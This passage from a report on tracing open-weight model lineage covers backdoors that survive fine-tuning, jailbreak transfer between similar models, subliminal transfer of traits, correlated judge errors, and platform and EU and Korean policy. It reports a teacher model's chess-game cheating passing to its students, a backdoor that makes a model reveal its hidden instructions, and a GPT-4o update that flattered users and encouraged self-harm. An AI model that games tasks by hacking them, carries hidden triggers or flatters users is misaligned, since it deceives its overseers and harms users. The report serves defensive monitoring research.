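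Fine-tuning did nearly all the damage to the backdoor, and reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. A short calculation helps to explain why some backdoors last longer. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the command. One harmless training update of step size η changes it to approximately

L − η (g_b · g_c),

where g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the harmless training loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the harmless update strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the update erodes it. The strengthened version in the table comes from an attacker who trains the model further before release, so that the backdoor starts out stronger and conflicts less with ordinary programming data.

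The largest model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 6.7% afterwards, so a buyer who compared it with the original release would have noticed that something was wrong. The two smaller models had solved none of the tasks to begin with, so a drop in score could not have revealed the attack.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. The trigger is the length of the input instead of a particular word. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by subject, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so an accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor.

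### Attacks that work on similar models

Most flaws are accidental, and a common one is weakness to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. They sent each prompt ten times to 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and an AI judge scored how useful each reply would be to an attacker.

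They also ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours among the activations. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour links they share, divided by the number found in either. For every pair of models, they tested how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted its success on the other.

Strong jailbreaks always transferred well between highly similar models. Transfer between dissimilar models varied, and some pairs still shared many weaknesses. Similarity and transfer were more closely related for models with at least 14 billion weights. However, all 20 models were developers' own releases, so the experiment doesn't show how often a jailbreak for a base model works on derivatives made by other people.

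A second experiment shows that similarity makes jailbreaks transfer more often even without inherited weights. Angell and colleagues trained a Qwen model on a Gemma model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, which raised the two models' similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the Qwen student then succeeded more often against its Gemma teacher. Two other pairs from different families gave the same result. A monitor who warned only the owners of a model's descendants would miss models that became similar in this way.

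*One Leak Away* (2025) used the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat to predict which jailbreaks would also work on its fine-tuned descendants. About 75% of the predictions were correct for a descendant that the predictor was not trained on. An examiner could use such predictions to choose which attacks to try first on a descendant.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too, but mostly when both models had the same base model.

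Their explanation relies on the shared starting point. Suppose the base has weights W and the teacher is a slightly changed copy with weights W + Δ. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. A student that starts at W and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that movement with Δ is

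Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The step therefore never takes the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student with a different base has a different J, so this guarantee disappears.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, measured how much a common base model matters. They told Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, had it write a million number sequences, and trained two student models on those same sequences. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the adapter. The Llama student did so in a few percent of answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

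In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested two parts of a common base separately, using small Pythia models that share their starting weights, the order of their training data, both or neither. For each combination, they trained many students and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no special preference.

| What teacher and student share | Students with a stronger preference than any control | Median increase among those students |
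|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A common base is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger when students learn from the teacher's written numbers. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead, pairs with the same base had no consistent advantage.

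Tang, Anand and Paulo also found an error in the lineage records of these research models. Some variants listed as starting from different random weights had started from the same ones, so the researchers had to train replacements.

Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it peaked at medium adapter ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found no such peak. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 adapter produced a cat preference in 87% of answers and full fine-tuning in only 3%. But full fine-tuning also passed on the preference with far more data, so the effect is not unique to adapters.

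Another result from Nief and colleagues is more important for examiners. They trained a Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). At one adapter rank, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. An examiner who left out the prompt would have missed most of the change.

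In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed more worrying traits than a love of wolves from teacher models to their students. One teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. Its students trained only on number sequences and the probabilities the teacher gave to each number. They answered 23.5% of questions with female names in French, and none of those with male names. Another teacher cheated at a chess game that a model can win only by hacking. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

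Dubiński and colleagues tested transfer to a different base model only once, using letter counting, and found none. But variants within a family may be similar enough for transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), signs of a trait in number sequences carried over, somewhat weakly, between two versions of the same OLMo model.

In a model atlas, such a teacher and student are siblings, with no arrow between them. If the invented hospital's model had a hidden flaw and generated training data for another derivative of Qwen3.8-27B, the flaw could spread without anyone copying the hospital's weights. After finding a flaw in one derivative, a monitor should therefore also check which siblings were trained on that model's output.

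### Shared mistakes without a shared ancestor

Two models may also make the same mistake because they learned from the same web pages, or because both are accurate enough to miss only the most misleading questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models from one leaderboard on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, while 13% would be expected by chance. For 71 models from another leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

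They then used a regression to estimate what contributes to this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points and sharing a company added 6.6. Agreement was about 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 15 points higher when both were two standard deviations more accurate. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in both models added 13.5.

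Accuracy can therefore matter more than family. Some of the effect of accuracy may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both correctly answer a wrongly marked question would count as sharing an error. The regression has no term for inherited weights, so it can't show how much of the family effect comes from descent and how much from similar data and training.

Extreme agreement is still a useful clue to ancestry. When a Llama model that processes images and the text model it was based on both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, the figure was 99.87%, or about four disagreements in 3,100 questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Such close agreement would justify a proper lineage test, though it doesn't prove that one descends from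 the other.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. On questions with four options, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is 0.36. Two models that are each right half the time would agree on 33.3% by chance, so they would get the same κ by agreeing on only 57%. The full version of κ uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of just their final answers. Even after correcting for chance agreement, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Unrelated models' activations also partly converge as the models improve, which might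 be one reason.

An AI judge can miss flaws it shares with the model it is judging. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor who tests the descendants of a Qwen model should therefore not rely on a Qwen judge alone.

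To find out whether a flaw comes from a common ancestor, an examiner again needs to compare the descendants with unrelated models that have similar accuracy and, if possible, similar training data. If the unrelated models have the flaw just as often, ancestry explains little, and a warning that covers only the descendants would leave out other affected models.

### When a parent's evaluation carries over

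None of these studies ran the same safety evaluation on a large sample of parent models and the models derived from them, so there is only indirect evidence that one model's result applies to its relatives. That evidence is stronger for bad results than for good ones.

A flaw in a parent is a good reason to test its descendants, but those tests need more trials than the test of the parent. The backdoor that Zhan and colleagues planted worked every time in the parent, so one trial was enough to reveal it. In a child where it works 7% of the time, an examiner who knows the trigger needs 42 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.93⁴² is just under 0.05. Even if none of those trials sets off the backdoor, it could still work at a lower rate.

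A good result holds for an exact copy of the file, provided the copy runs with the same chat template, instructions and safeguards. A quantised copy should get at least a short retest, because quantisation moves a model about as far on the log-likelihood map as fine-tuning does.

A parent model's good safety result may not hold after fine-tuning, even if nobody intends to weaken the model's safeguards. When Angell and colleagues trained student models on harmless answers, they added 5,120 examples of refusals because fine-tuning can degrade safety. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on many other subjects. If someone has deliberately removed a model's refusals, the parent's refusal rate doesn't predict how often that model will refuse.

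An examiner also can't assume that a small change to the weights is safe. The adapter that effectively passed on a love of cats had rank 1, the lowest possible. Methods that keep a child close to its parent also have mixed effects. In another study that Feng and colleagues cite, a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs kept harmful training from affecting other subjects. But similar penalties strengthened the transfer of hidden traits in Feng and colleagues' own experiments.

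Some safety evaluations conclude only that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. That conclusion may not hold for a derivative, even if its refusals and other safeguards are intact, because the derivative may have skills that its parent lacked. For example, some of Mistral 7B's descendants are better at mathematics than it is. An examiner therefore has to measure a dangerous skill again in any derivative whose training might have improved it.

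## Who could act on such a map, and with what effect?

A list of a flawed model's descendants prevents harm only if someone who has the list can warn users, take down a file, enforce a rule or switch to another model. Hosting platforms, base-model developers, governments and the people who run the models each have some of these powers.

Monitoring whole platforms is still mostly a proposal. Casper and colleagues consider tracing the heritage of every model in the ecosystem desirable but not tractable with current infrastructure and methods. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues still described monitoring released models as methodologically underdeveloped in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Governments have used lineage evidence on a smaller scale, notably in a South Korean competition that began with five teams.

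### Hosting platforms

A platform decides whether to accept an upload, what to show beside it, who may download it and whether to remove it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can use the model without going through the developer, so Tse and colleagues regard platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, also known as Zhipu AI. Z.AI has an interest in rules that leave much of the work to platforms, but the point about control applies to any open-weight developer.

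Casper and colleagues, who include a researcher at Hugging Face, write that model-hosting platforms can struggle to identify and remove models that break their content policies. They call for shared infrastructure that can evaluate thousands of models, and suggest it could include methods for tracing lineage. The obstacles they list are the number of models, the constant arrival of new ones and the variety of architectures.

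Keeping up with new uploads would need little hardware. At its 2026 growth rate, Hugging Face gains about 2,500 models a day, though actual uploads are somewhat higher because this figure leaves out deleted models. If each of the 2,500 took ten minutes to download and start, about 17 machines running day and night could keep pace, with a few more to run the test questions. If the screen wrongly flagged 1% of harmless uploads, reviewers would have about 25 false alarms a day to check.

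A platform can respond to a match in several ways, and the more severe ones need more evidence:

- It can show the inferred parent beside the one the uploader named. If the match is wrong, the uploader can ask for a correction.
- It can copy the base model's warnings and licence terms to the descendant's page.
- It can ask people to verify their identity before they download the model.
- It can remove the model.

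A good lineage match is enough for the first two. Restricting or removing a model also requires a test of its behaviour and a platform rule that the model breaks. A model without refusals may not break any rule.

After removing a variant, the platform can block identical copies by their cryptographic hash, a short code computed from every byte of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a quantised copy would get through. Comparing a copy's weights with those of the removed variant could catch many such repackaged copies.

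The EU's AI Act gives platforms little legal reason to do any of this. Its main duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider". When a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the European Commission considers the developer, rather than the platform, to be the provider.

### Base-model developers

A developer that runs its own model can fix a mistake for all users at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. As Casper and colleagues point out, it couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

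An open-weight developer can publish a corrected model, but the makers of derivatives choose whether to adopt it. With a list of derivatives, the developer could contact the makers of the most widely used ones first.

Derivatives can also inform the developer's next release. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can fully release the weights of a green-zone model, and a model qualifies only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for "uncensored" or maliciously fine-tuned variants. Yellow means a restricted or staged release, and red means no release until the developer has evaluated the model again. Before release, the developer can estimate what others will do to a model by attacking its safeguards and can also check what people actually did to its previous model by examining the derivatives.

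Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access through an online service, and Z.AI published the weights last. A staged release also gives a developer time to prepare for tracing derivatives. Before any exist, the developer could store hashes of its training checkpoints, keep a private record of the order of its training data and choose secret test prompts.

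Few developers report doing anything of the kind. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of the most downloaded model from each of ten organisations, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and several image and video generators. None mentioned methods for tracing a model's provenance, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, had reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the model. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may have methods its report doesn't mention. Their review covers models that were popular in October 2025.

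Licences give developers some legal power over models derived from theirs, but Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on use don't reliably carry over when someone uploads a derivative. Matching weights could help a developer show that a permissively licensed model was derived from its own restrictively licensed one, and the developer could then ask the platform to restore the terms. This wouldn't work for a distilled model, which contains none of the licensed weights. The developer would have to rely on terms that cover the use of its model's outputs, and prove that the distilled model's maker had used those outputs.

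### Recorded lineage and inferred lineage

All the methods compared so far infer a model's history from the finished model. Its makers could instead record that history while building it, which would avoid many of the statistical problems but would require their cooperation.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who has to prepare it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared parent | the base model that the uploader names | the uploader | may be missing or false |
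| Signed model file | who published the file, and that nobody has changed it since | the publisher | doesn't show whether the description is true |
| AI bill of materials | the base models, data and licences that the maker lists | every maker in the chain | one missing or false entry breaks the chain |
| Watermark | descent from a marked model | the base-model developer | later changes can erase it |
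| Cryptographic proof of training | that training followed a stated process | whoever trained the model | needs too much computation for large models |
| Comparison of finished models | similarity to a candidate parent | nobody | false matches; the parent must be among the candidates |

A publisher signs a model by computing the file's hash and signing that hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model. The invented hospital's list would contain the hash of Qwen3.8-27B, a description of the medical dialogues and the licences for both. The person who later merged the hospital's model with another would list the hashes of both parent models. A monitor could follow these hashes back to the original release without comparing any weights.

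Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave out the parent and still sign the file. Even so, accurate records make it easier to infer where models came from. If an uploader names a parent, the platform only has to compare two models, which takes little computing time, instead of searching thousands of candidates. It can then focus on uploads with no declared parent and those whose declared parent doesn't match.

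Watermarks don't depend on the honesty of later makers, but many are fragile. Some methods add the signal while the model generates text, and anyone who runs the model can switch this off. Others build the signal into the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, current watermarks for identifying a model's text can become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning, all of which are routine. No standard test measures how well watermarks survive combinations of changes, such as quantisation followed by fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues' watermark survived distillation in their experiments, which suggests that durability can improve.

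Proof of training would provide the strongest record. A developer could use cryptography to prove that it had excluded a certain type of harmful data, or applied a particular kind of safety training, without revealing the rest of the process. Generating such a proof for billions of weights and trillions of pieces of data currently takes far too much computation. Casper and colleagues expect these methods to suit only niche uses even if they become practical. A proof would also apply to one exact set of weights, so it would not cover a copy that someone altered afterwards.

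### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

South Korea's government has made decisions based on model lineage. Its 1.46 trillion won national AI project funds a shrinking group of teams to build Korean models that don't depend on foreign technology. The call for proposals required teams to develop their models domestically "from design to pre-training", with no licensing problems from other companies' models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. But in January 2026 an official at the science ministry said the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed.

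The ministry had given a more concrete test during the dispute over Upstage's Solar model. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* that a model qualified if its weights had started from random values, rather than from trained weights, and its developer could verify this with complete training logs and checkpoints.

Because of that distinction, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud in the first round as well as NC AI, the only team it would have eliminated on scores alone. Naver had used the weights of a Qwen vision encoder without modification, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation*. The encoder made up about 12% of the weights in Naver's model, by an industry estimate. Naver had broken no licence, but the ministry said that a team using open-source components had to reset the weights and retrain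 them on its own data.

The procedure also had a weakness that other governments should avoid. The ministry didn't consider Naver's explanation that it had its own encoder and had made little use of Qwen's, because the evaluation had already begun. Companies then had ten days to object to the results. Unclear criteria made the problem worse, and by June the government was revising its guidelines after consulting the industry, as The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?* describes.

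The project also had goals other than independence. Money Today (2026) reports that in the August round, Motif received high marks for developing its own architecture and tokenizers but a disappointing result for usability. The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate programme for frontier AI is due to start a month later, and that it is unclear how the government will divide the work between it and the existing project.

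The rule works because the government controls the money and can demand records from a handful of companies. A platform can't expect hundreds of thousands of hobbyists to keep training logs. The rule also doesn't address safety, since a model trained from random weights may be as likely to help with an attack as any other. It mainly detects copied weights, so a team could start from random weights, keep perfect logs and still train on text generated by a Chinese model. Whether that text counted as the team's own data would be a separate question.

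### The EU's one-third test

The EU has to decide when someone who changes a model takes on legal duties for the result. Under the European Commission's general principle, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Tse and colleagues still described the test this way in November 2026. Because such changes are hard to measure, the Commission uses computing power as an indicator. According to its *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

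Few derivatives come close to the threshold. Suppose a developer trained a 28-billion-weight base model on 30 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 5 × 10²⁴ in total. Someone who fine-tunes the whole model would have to use more than 10 trillion tokens to become its provider. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals would take a millionth as much computation, and editing the refusals out directly takes even less.

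Lineage matters to this calculation because the threshold depends on how much computing power the original model took. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 200 billion tokens in the example. Identifying the original model could therefore raise the threshold fiftyfold, if its developer has published the figures needed for the estimate.

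Modifiers who do become providers have to document only their own changes and the new training data. The duties are heavier for a model with "systemic risk", meaning one as capable as the most advanced models. The Commission presumes this for models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Anyone who becomes the provider of a modified version of such a model has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

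The one-third threshold misses the changes that matter most to a safety monitor. An "uncensored" variant can be far more dangerous than its parent, yet its maker will almost never use enough computing power to reach the threshold. Capabilities can also change a lot with little training, as the Mistral descendant that doubled its parent's mathematics score probably shows. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission says that each case needs its own assessment, so a regulator might be able to apply the general principle to a dangerous modification that used little computing power. The regulator would then need evidence of what had changed, and running the same tests on both models would provide it more directly than an estimate of computing power.

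If the modifier isn't a provider, the original developer may still bear some responsibility. The Commission transfers duties to the modifier above the threshold partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how large modifications change a model's systemic risk. This reasoning suggests that developers of models with systemic risk should plan for smaller, more predictable changes, including the removal of refusals. But according to Tse and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes it as unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

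The EU has stronger powers over the developers themselves. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

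Martino Lena argues that these powers don't reveal enough about developers' choices, such as what they count as a conclusive safety test and when they stop testing. Comparing a model's public derivatives would give the AI Office evidence the developer hadn't selected. If hundreds of derivatives had lost their safeguards after ordinary fine-tuning, for example, the Office could ask whether the developer had tested for this before release.

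Another EU rule depends on purpose and behaviour instead of lineage. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a new ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, and people who use a system to produce such content. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The rule concerns AI systems, so it is less clear how it applies to a small adapter that does nothing until someone combines it with an image model. Comparing adapters could help investigators find renamed copies of one they already know is illegal.

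### Rules about distillation and national origin

A government may want to restrict models from a rival country, or models that a rival distilled from domestic companies' products. Whether anyone can enforce the rule depends on how it defines those models. For example, DeepSeek made one student model by training Llama-3.1-8B, an American model, on answers from R1, a Chinese one. If a US rule defined a Chinese model by its inherited weights, a comparison with Llama would suggest that the student was American. A rule could instead cover any model trained on a Chinese model's answers, but the student's weights wouldn't reveal whose answers it was trained on.

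Inherited weights are the easier basis for a rule. An examiner with the model's weights could test whether a model such as Cursor's Composer 2 descends from Kimi, whatever name Cursor sells it under. But unless the rule set a limit, it would cover every later derivative, including ones that a domestic company had retrained and tested thoroughly. A government worried about backdoors might accept this. If it worried about user data reaching a foreign company, it should look at who runs the model, because downloaded weights don't send data anywhere unless the software around them does.

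Enforcing rules against distillation requires evidence from the company whose model is the alleged teacher, because similar outputs may reflect only shared training data. The company can check its records for accounts that sent millions of questions and the answers they received. It could also watermark its model's answers, and finding that watermark in the other model's outputs would be difficult to explain as a coincidence. Without such records or a watermark, similar outputs justify an investigation but not a penalty.

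### AI safety institutes and the people who run models

Government institutes that test AI models usually can't remove one from a platform. Their main decision is what to test, and a map could help them avoid testing near-duplicates. An institute with capacity for 100 full evaluations might learn little from the 100 most downloaded models, many of which are quantised copies of the same few releases. It could instead test one model from each of 80 families and use the other 20 evaluations for derivatives that have unusual scores or no longer refuse harmful requests. If it published the results with hashes of the tested files, platforms could attach the results to exact copies.

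People who run a model have the most complete power over it, since they can switch it off, but they often lack the information to know when they should. The EU exempts many open-source developers from the duty to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, partly because the weights and other details are public. A hospital that runs a derivative of a flawed base model may therefore have only the model card, which could fail to mention the base model.

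The hospital could keep a list of the hashes of its model files. When someone published a warning about a flawed base model, the hospital would check the list for exact matches and compare its other models of the same architecture with that base. It could do this on its own computers without telling anyone which models it uses. If it found a descendant, it could test it for the flaw and decide whether to replace it.

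Customers of an online service don't have the model file. They can use the weaker tests that compare outputs, or they can require the supplier to provide a bill of materials and to tell them when it changes the underlying model. Large customers can put this in a contract, while individuals mostly have to trust the supplier.

### Objections to monitoring

Takedowns cannot stop people who have already downloaded a model from using and sharing it, which is the most common objection to them. But Tse and colleagues distinguish between the skilled teams that can strip a model's safeguards and the ordinary users who download the result. The largest models also need substantial computing power to run or fine-tune. Removing the easiest source may therefore deter many casual users, particularly if the platform also blocks renamed copies. Nobody has measured how many of them would find the model elsewhere.

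Monitoring also misses unpublished models, such as one that a criminal group fine-tunes on its own machines. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable online services, which might show how people misuse similar open-weight models. They acknowledge that this doesn't close the gap. A public map is better suited to finding accidental flaws and widely shared variants, and governments shouldn't treat a lack of visible problems on a public platform as evidence that private misuse is rare.

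False matches would hurt small developers more than large ones. Upstage had the records to answer an accusation within a day, but a student who fine-tunes models at home may have none. A platform can reduce the harm by telling the uploader before it acts, showing the evidence, allowing an appeal and keeping uncertain matches private. These steps take staff time and would leave some harmful models online for longer. The delay hardly matters for a lineage label, but if a model gives working instructions for an attack, the platform might have to suspend downloads during the appeal.

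A public map could also help people find dangerous models. It would add little for those who want a model without refusals, because a keyword search already finds thousands. But a public ranking by hacking ability could reveal models that almost nobody knew about, since most of the exceptional models that Kahana and colleagues discovered had no description of the skill they excelled at. A monitor could publish lineage, which helps users respond to warnings, and share scores for dangerous skills only with platforms and safety institutes. Anyone could still download the models and repeat the tests, but testing a whole platform would take much more effort than reading a list.

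Researchers who study backdoors and hidden traits have to build models with those defects, and others need copies to check the results. An automatic screen would flag many of these models, so researchers have reason to worry about how platforms would treat their work. A platform could keep the models available to verified users instead of removing them. Under the Commission's guidelines, an open-source developer can require reasonable user verification without losing its exemptions, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by nationality.

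Small developers need not do the monitoring. Platforms can compare weights without asking uploaders to do anything, and Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for models well below the frontier. Some developers of base models already restrict outside evaluation. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and use legal terms or technical barriers to obstruct evaluations of their safeguards. Outside monitors would need protection from legal action before they could test derivatives and publish their findings.
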